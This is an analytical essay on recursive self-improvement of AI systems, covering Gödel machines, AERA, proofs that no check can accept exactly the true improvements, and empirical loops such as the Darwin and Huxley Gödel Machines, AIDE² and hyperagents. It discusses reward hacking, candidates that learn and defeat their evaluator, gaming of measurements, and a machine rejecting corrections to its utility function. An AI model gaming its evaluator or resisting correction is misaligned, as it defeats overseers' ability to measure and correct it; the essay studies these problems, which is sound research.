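The machine may replace even its utility function, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the current one. Without this condition, it could install a function that awards a million units for doing nothing. The current function gives a low value to a future spent doing nothing, so the machine could never prove this change to be an improvement. It might, however, accept a function that is quicker to compute and leads to the same decisions.

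A machine that accepts only changes proved to be improvements judges any new criterion by its old one. If the designer mistakenly made the original criterion reward the wrong thing, the machine will normally reject a correction, because the corrected machine would do worse by the original criterion.

A Gödel machine verifies improvements against a utility function chosen beforehand, which need not reward intelligence. Schmidhuber mentions a task in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action forever, as quickly as possible. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This is an improvement by its utility function, but the machine would score far lower on both Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and Chollet's. To make the machine pursue intelligence, a designer would have to write a definition of intelligence into the axioms, and would face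 the same choices of tasks, weights and resources as the designer of a test.

The machine will also miss some improvements. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore useful rewrites that it can't prove are useful. Schmidhuber replies that humans couldn't do much without a proof either. This is doubtful, since engineers constantly adopt changes because they worked in trials.

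### Judging a change by its effects

Nivel, Thórisson, Schmidhuber and colleagues point out in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) that nobody had built a Gödel machine, and that finding good rewrites would require either extraordinary foresight in choosing the axioms or a search needing an infeasible amount of computation. Their own system, AERA, evaluates a change by how well it works in practice.

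AERA's knowledge consists of small rules, called models, each of which predicts that one kind of event will follow another. When a prediction fails, or the system reaches a goal unexpectedly, it looks through recent events for a possible cause and adds new models. It then scores each model by

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model that has made one prediction and got it right has a reliability of 0.5. After 90 correct predictions out of 100, it has 0.89. The 1 added to the number of predictions gives untested models little influence on what the system does. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, it goes on making predictions, but the rest of the system doesn't use them. The system uses them again if the model's reliability recovers, and deletes the model if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold.

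AERA's designers deliberately prevented it from changing some parts of itself. It can't rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because it might then escape the constraints they had set. The algorithms that create and score models are also fixed, so AERA can learn a great deal, but it doesn't get better at learning by redesigning those algorithms.

Nivel and colleagues tested a prototype, S1, by having it watch two people hold an interview and then take the place of either one. In a simple version, where the interviewer asked for objects to be moved around a table, S1 needed to watch for about two and a half minutes. A harder version, about recycling, had a vocabulary of 100 words and required about 20 hours of observation, or 8,000 turns of conversation. They found no errors by S1 after either period. When an interviewee deliberately talked for too long, S1 predicted that the interview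 would overrun and interrupted.

This was a good result for 2013, especially as the system started with little knowledge of the task. It is weaker as evidence of general self-improvement, because the two people were developers of the system and the interviews stayed within a narrow set of topics.

A system that judges changes by experience can adopt useful ones that nobody could prove to be useful, but it keeps harmful changes until the harm appears. A run of lucky predictions can also make a bad model look good. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that rewrites would be useless if the environment were too deceptive, but they don't think AERA needs protection against destructive rewrites, because it changes in very small steps and removes whatever fails. That is reasonable for interviews, where an error does little harm. But they want similar systems to control machinery such as power grids,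 where one bad prediction could do serious damage before the model's reliability had time to fall.

### A candidate that defeats every check

A system that requires proof rejects some good changes, and one that relies on experience accepts some bad ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no automatic check that works for all programs can accept every improvement and nothing else.

The check receives the current program *p* and a candidate *q*, and it must always finish with a verdict. The proof works even with a very simple score: a program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually prints 1 and stops, and it scores 0 otherwise. The construction has three steps:

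1. Let *p* be a program that prints 0, so its score is 0.
2. Write a candidate *q* that begins by running the check on *p* and *q*.
3. If the check approves *q*, have *q* print 0. If the check rejects *q*, have *q* print 1.

If the check approves *q*, then *q* scores 0, so the check has accepted a change that is no better than *p*. If the check rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1, so the check has missed an improvement. The candidate *q* needs access to its own code to run the check on itself, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that such a program exists. A computer has verified the proof.

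The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program does, such as its average reward or its success rate on a set of tasks, as long as some program scores higher than another.

The result is closely related to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Once *p* is fixed, "scores higher than *p*" is a property of this kind. *The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges that its first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's, but it adds an explicit candidate that uses the check's verdict to defeat the check. A real system could do something similar by learning what its evaluator approves of, which is one route to reward hacking.

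Yampolskiy applied Rice's theorem to intelligence in 2015. Any search through all possible programs would need a test to identify the very intelligent ones, and no test can do this for arbitrary programs. He added that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem.

### Searching, tossing coins and keeping the check secret

*The Self-Improvement Problem* also proves that no searcher can always find an improvement when a list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. Such a searcher would often be enough for a developer, who may not need a verdict on every candidate. For the proof, suppose the first proposal is a program that runs the searcher, then prints 0 if the searcher chose it and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of the current program. If the searcher picks the first proposal, that program prints 0 and is not an improvement.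 If it doesn't, the program prints 1 and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a check tosses, say, ten coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on any pair of programs. An ordinary program could run it on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and take the majority answer. That answer would always be right, so this program would be the perfect check that the first theorem rules out.

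Hiding the check's code makes it harder to build the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists, so a perfect guarantee is still impossible. A program that proposes changes can also learn to predict a hidden check's decisions from its past acceptances and rejections. A check that changes with experience is no safer in principle, because for each state it can be in, there is a candidate that defeats it. The theorems don't apply to a check that consults a human, but humans also make mistakes.

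### Bounded tests

The guarantees hold again if both the scoring and the search are limited. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within *T* steps, and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. The searcher can then run every proposal. It will return an improvement if there is one within these limits, and it will never return anything else.

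The self-referring candidate scores 0 here because it can't finish within *T* steps. To obtain the verdict, it has to run the searcher, which itself simulates candidates for up to *T* steps.

A similar guarantee holds for tasks in which a program interacts with an environment, if the number of steps, actions and observations is finite and the probabilities and rewards are exact fractions. But the calculation, though certain to finish, may take too long to be practical. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there can be 10²⁰ histories to consider.

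A larger problem is that the guarantee concerns only the bounded score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a series of programs in which the bounded score rises at every step while the true score falls. Each program solves some tasks quickly, solves others only after the time limit, and fails the rest. Each update turns one slow success into a fast one and another slow success into a failure. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

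| Version | Fast successes (bounded score) | Slow successes | Failures | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A check that applies the bounded score without error accepts all five updates, but the final version solves half as many tasks as the original. No program in the series refers to itself or tries to deceive anyone.

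Whether this is a loss depends on how useful late answers are. If a controller has to brake within a second, the bounded score matters and version 5 is the best. If the time limit was there only to save resources during testing, the loop has removed half of the system's ability. An occasional test with a much longer limit would reveal this at the first update. Nobody yet knows how well such retests would work against a system that adapts to their schedule.

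### What the impossibility result leaves open

The theorems rule out a check that is perfect for every possible program, but they don't show how often a good check would be wrong about the programs that people or AI systems write. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop (the halting problem), but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do.

A check can also avoid one kind of error completely if it tolerates the other. Rejecting everything prevents all false approvals, and accepting everything prevents all missed improvements. The Gödel machine is a more useful example. If its axioms are true, it accepts only real improvements, but it must miss infinitely many of them. One reason is that *p* may score 0 because it runs forever, and running it can never confirm this. So no algorithm can list all the true improvements, although one can list everything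 that a proof system proves. If the proofs missed only finitely many improvements, adding those to the algorithm's list would complete it, which is impossible.

Missing some improvements may be acceptable. A check that never approves a bad change must reject the self-referring candidate *q*, but this loses only a program that prints 1. Missing most of the useful improvements would matter much more, and that could easily happen to a machine that needs a formal proof about a complicated world. Schmidhuber answers the objection from Rice's theorem by noting that a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life, so infinite classes of programs are irrelevant to it. This is a good answer to the claim that the machine could never prove anything useful, but it doesn't show that the proofs would be short enough to find.

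Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends Rice's theorem to safety. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the system's next change to itself. He accepts that one can decide whether a single fixed, finite system is safe as it stands, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. He also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This seems too strong, because a system that adopts only changes proved safe can keep changing for as long as it finds such proofs, although it will reject some safe changes.

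### The argument from Tarski's theorem

A more sweeping argument, from an internet forum, is that no system can assess itself at all. It relies on a theorem that Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, which states that a sufficiently rich formal language can't contain a correct definition of truth for its own sentences. If it did, one could use the definition to construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is false". Defining truth for the language therefore requires a richer one. On this argument, a program would have to be more advanced than itself to evaluate its own performance.

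The conclusion doesn't follow, because measuring performance rarely requires a definition of truth for a whole language. A program that forecasts rain can count its errors by checking the next day's weather. An evaluator also doesn't have to be more capable than what it evaluates. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can be extremely hard, but anyone who can multiply can check them.

The proposal that accompanies the argument allows improvement to be measured externally, by the amount of storage space a program has taken over. But if external measures are acceptable, Tarski's theorem gives no reason to prefer storage space to a set of puzzles with known answers. Storage space is also a poor proxy for intelligence, since a program can fill a disk with copies of what it already has.

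A narrower version of the argument does apply to the Gödel machine. Yampolskiy cites Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose the machine could switch to a proof searcher twice as fast. It may easily prove that the new searcher will find the same proofs sooner. But to prove that acting on those proofs sooner will bring more reward, it may also have to show that they will be correct, which it has no general way to do.

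*Tarski's truth sentences and MIRI's AI*, a forum post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's hope of proving that self-improving AI will remain friendly, discusses whether successive systems should have ever richer languages. Löb's theorem suggests a difficulty in the opposite direction, because a machine can sometimes prove the soundness of axioms weaker than its own, but not of its own or stronger ones. If every machine required such a proof before handing over to its successor, each generation would have to reason from weaker axioms than the last.

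## Whether a higher test score means better successors

A system that can't prove its changes helpful has to choose among them by a score, and the 2007 loop works only if high scorers also write good successors. *A fitness test of a fitness test* (2007), which the same blogger wrote a month after describing the loop, turns this condition into a standard for intelligence tests. By this standard, a test is good if the programs that do well on it tend to write programs that do even better. One could then compare two tests by running the loop with each and counting how often a new program beats the record. Counting records per hour would also penalise tests that take too long.

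The blogger worried about trivial solutions. A test that gives every program a perfect score fails the standard, because no program can ever beat the record. Random scores are harder to exclude, since some programs would still occasionally set a record by chance. But they fail the version of the standard that requires a correlation, because a parent's random score doesn't predict its children's scores.

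Some useless tests pass both versions of the standard. For example, if a test scores each program by when it was written, every new program sets a record, and parents with higher scores have children with higher scores. To exclude such tests, the blogger proposed building every candidate test around a kernel of real problems, such as compressing a string or predicting a sequence of numbers. But someone has to choose the kernel, so the standard can only help to choose among tests that already measure something relevant.

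In 2007 nobody could check whether good scorers wrote good successors, because no program could usefully rewrite itself. Language models changed that.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs of the original Gödel machine with trials on coding problems. Their system consists of coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with a program that gives the model instructions and tools. The model stays fixed, and the agents edit the program. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has five steps:

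1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working children are less likely.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to a copy of its own code, which makes a child.
4. The child tries 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

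After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests agents on making changes to existing Python projects. In a separate run, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs and a step for reviewing proposed solutions.

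Zhang and colleagues call it a "key assumption" that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding, and hence a better ability to self-modify. Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, goes further in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, and treats the higher scores as showing that the system "has also gotten better at improving itself".

The assumption is reasonable because an agent that edits its own program is doing a coding task. But a benchmark task comes with a description of what to change, while an agent that wants to improve itself first has to work out what is wrong with it. An agent could get much better at carrying out instructions without getting better at deciding what to change. The archive also keeps weak agents in case they lead to better ones, which would be unnecessary if the score perfectly predicted how good an agent's successors would be.

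Zhang and colleagues have some direct evidence. Their full system beat a version in which the first agent made all the modifications. So letting improved agents do the modifying helped over the course of a run, though that doesn't establish that any particular high scorer was a good parent.

### Judging a version by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, object that a high scorer may have unproductive children while a modest one founds a successful line. They judge each agent by its "clade", a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is

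tasks passed by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its children pass 18 of 40, while agent B passes 9 of 20 and its children pass 26 of 40. A has the higher score of its own, 60% to 45%, but B's clade, which combines its results with its children's, passes 35 of 60 tasks to A's 30 of 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would therefore usually choose B to write the next agent. The choice is partly random, so agents with few results are still sometimes chosen. The machine also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing instead of finishing a fixed batch of tasks.

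The system's name refers to a theorem. If one knew exactly how good the best agent in each clade would turn out to be, one could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The working system uses the estimate above instead of this exact value. The theorem also assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated without side effects, that finding proofs uses no resources and that every modification uses the same amount.

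Wang and colleagues tested the estimate on finished runs. For each agent, they recorded the best average score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself, and measured how well different selection scores correlated with this later success. The comparison covers the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), another system that edits its own code. For the clade measure, they removed the branch containing the best descendant, because the measure would otherwise have included part of the result it was meant to predict. The weighted figures give more weight to predictions based on more evaluations.

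| Selection score of | SWE-bench, 60 tasks, weighted | Same, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Same, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. With weighting, on the 60 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score accounts for about 8% of the variation in later success, SICA's score for 20% and the clade measure for 61%. Without weighting, the clade measure's lead on these tasks is much smaller.

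These figures are the best available answer to the 2007 question, and they show that high scorers tend to have better descendants, but the tendency is weak. Even this may overstate high scorers' ability to improve, because "later success" here measures the score descendants reach, not how much they gain over their parent. An agent at 50% whose best descendant reaches 51% counts as more productive than an agent at 30% whose best descendant reaches 48%. If every agent produced near-copies of itself, parents' scores would correlate strongly with their descendants' scores even though nothing was improving.

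For an agent without children, the clade measure is just the agent's own score, so it becomes informative only after the system has spent resources creating and testing descendants.

All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 tasks, and each was allowed 800 evaluations. SICA finished at 50.0% (30 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine at 53.3% (32) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine at 56.7% (34). These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. SICA also stopped after 360 evaluations because of repeated errors. The difference in computation is clearer. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed 1,231 hours of processor time and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 517, partly because the latter can create and test agents in parallel.

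A longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a stronger starting agent, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in Verified, the starting agent scored 34.8% and the evolved one 40.1%, a difference of about 11 tasks. A leading human-built agent scored 39.6% with the same language model. So the evolved agent is probably better at coding in general, not only at the benchmark it was evolved on. Wang and colleagues did not test whether it is also better at writing successors.

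Darzi, Balija and He compared ways of choosing which edit to try next in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). They ran each method twelve times, with the same number of evaluations in each run. One method used the parent's own score, another used the clade, and a third used a formula that also takes the text of the proposed edit into account. The table gives the final agents' average scores on held-out tasks.

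| Benchmark and model | Parent's score | Clade | Parent's score and edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 84.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Polyglot, GPT-4o | 23.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

The clade method beat the parent's score in all four settings. If one treats the runs as independent, the two gaps on Polyglot are a little over two standard errors, and the two on HumanEval+ are less than one. The comparison isn't quite fair to the parent's score, though, because Darzi and colleagues used more than four fifths of that method's evaluations to fit its formula. That left enough for only 24 new agents in the main search, while the clade method tried 144 or 176. The third method had the same limitation and still did best, which suggests that the edit contains information that neither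 the parent's score nor its family history does.

### AIDE² and its hidden grade

The Darwin and Huxley machines use coding scores as a proxy for the ability to improve agents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, chose selection tasks closer to the work of improving AI systems. Their system, AIDE², has two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measure of its quality, and edits the code repeatedly until it has spent a fixed amount of money. The tasks come from three areas: training machine-learning models, devising algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and improving the programs that surround language models. The agent sees a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores.

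In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. If the rewritten agent gets a higher grade, it becomes the one to edit next. Because the inner agent never sees the private scores, it can't tune its solutions to them directly. The budget is fixed, so an agent can't raise its grade just by using more resources.

In one eight-day run without human help, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

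The final agent differs from the first mainly in its search method and its memory. The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into every request to the language model. The final one maintains five strategies, from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution. It also uses short summaries instead of the full history. This made requests 7 to about 50 times shorter on the held-out benchmarks, so the agent could make more attempts for the same amount of money.

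One new rule in the accepted code was meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the held-out runs, it never changed the choice. Another addition repaired the evaluation of one task, where a single failed test case had crashed the whole scoring script. Part of the rise in the grade may come from that repair rather than from better research.

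The held-out tests are therefore important. Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and a physics-based weather model. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. On the weather task, which was unlike anything in the selection set, the final agent found the same kind of improvement to the model's numerical methods in all three runs. The starting agent and the human-built one each found a comparable improvement in at most one run.

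But the grade did not rank the evolved agents correctly on every task. The agent accepted at step 47 had a lower grade than the final agent, from step 85, yet did better in the machine-learning competitions and on the weather model.

The evolved agents also did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and showed them the speed of each program in isolation. The researchers then put the programs into real training code and checked how much of the gain remained. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the human-built one. With 38 cases, the final agent hacked in about 12 and the human-built agent in about 15, so that difference could be chance. The drop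 from the first agent's 21 cases is harder to attribute to chance. Nobody knows which rewrites caused it, but one possibility is an added instruction telling the model that hidden data will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions.

AIDE² is good evidence that a loop can produce a better research agent, but not that the loop produced a better improver, the part of the system that proposes changes. The human-built agent ran the outer loop for all eight days. It edited the accepted rewrites, but none of them replaced it as the editor.

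### Why a rising score can't identify a better improver

Even when improved agents do take over the editing, a rising score doesn't show that they are better at it. Chen and colleagues give an example of a system with two states, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 from state A and 0.8 from state B. If an earlier improver starts from state A and a later one starts from state B, the later one gains more only because of its starting state.

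| | Gain from state A | Gain from state B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | **0.1 (observed)** | 0.8 |
| Later improver | 0.1 | **0.8 (observed)** |

The two improvers are equally effective, but the second had an easier task. Someone who saw only the two observed gains would wrongly conclude that the improver had become eight times as effective.

Two systems with the same score can differ in how easily they can be improved. For example, both may score zero, one because it can't solve the problems and the other because it writes its solutions in a format that the marking program rejects. A single edit fixes the second system.

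Score gains may also shrink even as the improver gets better, because a system near the maximum score is hard to improve. The 2007 proposal to count new records has the same weakness, because a test that leaves more room for higher scores will produce more records however well the programs write successors.

In AIDE², the pace of accepted rewrites varied widely even though the same agent proposed all of them. The outer loop accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the first took 2 steps and the third took another 22 after the second. If the improver had been changing too, someone might well have read the longer gaps as evidence that it was getting worse.

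More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues prove that if the system's state determines which improver is at work, each state appears with only one improver, however many times the loop runs. The records can therefore be exactly the same whether or not improvers matter.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison for the Darwin Gödel Machine only partly avoids this problem. A run with a fixed modifier and a run with a changing one soon contain different agents, so the modifiers being compared no longer work on the same agents. The comparison still helps someone decide whether to let the modifier change, because it measures the gain from the whole arrangement, but it can't show whether that gain comes from a better modifier or from better agents to modify.

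### The swap test

What would settle the matter is to run an earlier and a later improver on the same system, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test:

1. Make two identical copies of a starting system.
2. Give one copy to the earlier improver and the other to the later one.
3. Allow both the same budget.
4. Score the resulting systems on tasks that played no part in choosing either improver.

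The copies have to be identical, since two systems with equal scores may be in different states. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that both improvers should stay fixed during the comparison. It recommends repeating the comparison with several starting systems, because an improver may be suited to the system it developed with. It also recommends reporting the gain from each improver along with the difference between them. If the old improver lowers a system's score by 3 points and the new one lowers it by 1 point, the new one is 2 points better but still makes the system worse.

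Srikanth and colleagues ran such a comparison with AIDE² and called it the "ignition test". Starting from the research agent accepted at step 47, they ran the outer loop for 50 steps, three times with that agent as the improver and three times with the human-built one. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved improver and 0.782 with the human-built one.

The evolved improver came close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-built one after about 40, but with only three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. More runs would have cost too much. A moderate difference in either direction is still possible, so the result doesn't show that the two are equal. Still, it is a reason not to rely on the key assumption that a higher test score means better successors. The evolved agent had matched or beaten the human-built one on at least two of the held-out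 benchmarks, but showed no comparable advantage when it had to improve an agent.

Few researchers run the swap test, even when they claim a better improver. Chen and colleagues found 26 studies with that claim among the 90 in their survey. (AIDE², which doesn't make the claim, is not one of the 26.)

| Comparison reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same start, equal budget | 4 |
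| Same start, but no statement that budgets were equal | 3 |
| Changing improver against a fixed one over a run | 7 |
| Another kind of comparison | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Of the 23 studies with some comparison, 22 favoured the new method. In three of the four strict tests, the later improver was also better. In the fourth, of a program called STOP, the self-improved improver helped when it used GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. An improver's quality can thus depend on the language model it uses, so a result with one model may not hold for another.

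One of the positive results comes from a system called MetaRSI. Starting from the same system, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) reports that over five rounds the gains totaled 26.2 points with the updated improver and 20.7 with the original, and that in both cases each round tended to add less than the one before. MetaRSI therefore produced a better improver, but not the accelerating gains that I. J. Good had in mind. The improver may be getting better more slowly than the remaining improvements are getting harder.

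*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes "positive recursive gain" as a criterion for a single step of this kind. A step meets it if the new version can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than the version that produced it, or a greater improvement with the same resources. In the paper's example, a program looks for a binary word in an unsorted catalogue by dividing the entries according to their first bit, then their second, and so on, and sets aside the groups that don't match. With a catalogue of the eight three-bit words, the first search checks 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 bits. A later search for a word in the other half can start from the four entries already set aside, so it checks only 4 + 2 = 6 bits.

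The search method never changes, but its stored work makes later searches easier. This gain ends once the catalogue is fully sorted. The criterion therefore measures whether the next step becomes easier for the whole system, which is a weaker requirement than having a better method of improvement. A swap test that moves the improver without the stored work can distinguish the two.

### Hyperagents

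*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same first author, accepts that the key assumption holds at best for coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for instance, needn't get better at editing its own code. The paper also points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a fixed, hand-written procedure for deciding what to change. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a "meta agent" that proposes changes. The meta agent can edit both itself and the task agent.

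Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on two tasks: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and designing the rewards used to train a simulated four-legged robot. On held-out tasks, the paper-prediction score rose from 0 to 0.710 and the reward-design score from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers kept the meta agent fixed, the final scores were 0 and 0.213. In the runs where the meta agents could change, they had started on their own to record each version's results and write notes on what had worked. Later versions read these records before making changes.

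Zhang and colleagues measured the improver separately with "improvement@50", the rise in test score that a fixed meta agent achieves by generating up to 50 new task agents. They took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

An earlier version of this experiment moved both parts of the hyperagent together, so Chen and colleagues did not count it as a same-start comparison. The revision of 3 November 2026 moves each part separately.

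| Part taken from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 | The five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0.01, 0, 0, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.56, 0.10, 0, 0, 0.19 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

The comparison of "neither" with "meta agent only" is effectively a swap test. Both conditions start from the same task agent and generate the same number of new ones, so only the improver differs. The weakest run with the evolved meta agent gained 0.55, while the best run with the original gained 0.13. This result is much clearer than the one from AIDE², and the meta agents had not worked on this kind of task before.

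However, the starting task agent scored zero because it didn't write its grades in the required format. Like state B in the two-state example, it was one repair away from a large gain. The original meta agent usually failed to find that repair in 50 attempts, while the evolved ones always found it. That is a real difference in ability, but it doesn't show how the two would compare on a task agent that already worked well.

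Zhang and colleagues chose which hyperagents to transfer by how much their descendants had improved on them, not by the agents' own scores. They multiplied each descendant's gain by 0.6 for every generation it took, then averaged the results. Suppose an agent at 0.30 has children at 0.40 and 0.30 and a grandchild at 0.50. Its value is (0.10 × 0.6 + 0 + 0.20 × 0.36) / 3 = 0.044. An agent at 0.60 with children at 0.61 and 0.60 and a grandchild at 0.62 gets 0.0044, a tenth as much, although its line reaches a higher score. The clade measure of Wang and colleagues would rank the second agent higher.

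Zhang and colleagues repeated the transfer with agents from a Darwin Gödel Machine that they had adapted by hand to papers and robots. The agents had scored 0.590 and 0.348 on those tasks, not far below the hyperagents, but their median improvement@50 in mathematics grading was zero. High scores on one set of tasks had not made them good at producing successors for another. This may be partly because they still depended on a hand-written procedure that nobody had adapted to the new task.

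The advantage of the transferred hyperagents also shrank with time. In a longer experiment, the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The agents that started from scratch had nearly caught up by improving their own meta agents. To show that improvement compounds, an experimenter would need a series of swap tests in which each new improver beats the last by a growing margin.

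## Whether a score stays valid once a system selects on it

A swap test compares two improvers by the scores of the systems they produce, so any fault in the scores carries over to the comparison. Selection makes such faults worse. A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will keep real improvements, but it will also keep changes that scored well for another reason:

- **Luck:** a version happens to do well on the tasks it was given.
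- **Shared error:** the evaluator wrongly favours some quality, such as a confident tone, and the loop produces more of it. A second evaluator with the same weakness confirms the gain.
- **Gaming:** the system raises the score by exploiting or altering the way it is measured.

One can tell these apart by changing the tasks and the evaluator separately.

| Cause of the gain | New tasks, same evaluator | New tasks, evaluator with unrelated errors |
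|---|---|---|
| Luck | disappears | disappears |
| Shared error | remains | disappears |
| Gaming | remains if the trick still works | usually disappears |
| Real improvement | remains | remains |

A score can have none of the three faults and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the bounded score rose at every step while the true score fell.

### How far luck can carry a loop

Chen and colleagues calculate what a loop would report if it never improved anything. In their null model, the starting system and all *N* proposals are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an independent random error. The loop accepts a proposal whenever its measured score beats the best so far.

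The first proposal has an even chance of beating the starting system. The second has to score highest of three equally good systems, so its chance is 1/3, and the chance for proposal *i* is 1/(*i* + 1). The expected number of acceptances is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*N* + 1). The table also gives the expected false gain if the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Proposals | Expected acceptances | Expected false gain |
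|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 5.9 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 9.7 points |

On tasks that played no part in the selection, the expected gain is zero.

Real loops differ from this model in several ways. Versions tested on the same tasks tend to have similar errors in their scores, which shrinks the false gain. If every pair of errors correlates at 0.75, for example, the gain falls from 7.5 points to about 3.8. Many proposals are also worse than the current system, so they beat it by luck less often. Requiring a minimum margin reduces these lucky wins further.

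The three runs of AIDE², the loop that rewrites research agents, accepted seven, two and four rewrites, for a total of 13. The null model predicts 12.6, or 4.2 per run, if each run graded 99 proposals. Srikanth and colleagues don't give the number graded. The main run made 99 proposals, but those with bugs received no grade, and the other two runs have no published count. The missing numbers matter little, because the null model still predicts 3.5 acceptances per run with only 50 graded proposals. Luck alone would produce seven or more acceptances in about 11% of runs with 99 graded proposals.

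The size of the gain doesn't rule out luck either. The grade in the main run rose from 0.703 to 0.778, or 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, which is exactly what luck would produce if a single grade had an error of 3 points. Srikanth and colleagues don't report that error, though they describe differences of 0.4 to 0.7 points as small relative to the variation between runs.

Some details do count against luck. One early candidate scored 0.565, nearly 14 points below the starting agent, so the proposals were not all equally good. By chance alone, most records would also come early, because the best score so far becomes harder to beat. The null model predicts about 1.5 acceptances after step 20, and the main run had five. That many would occur by chance in only about 2% of runs, although picking the cut-off after seeing the results would make them look rarer than they are.

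The held-out results are much stronger evidence, because nobody used those tasks to choose a rewrite.

| Held-out benchmark | First agent | Final agent | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 7.4 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 0.678 | 0.722 | 3.5 |
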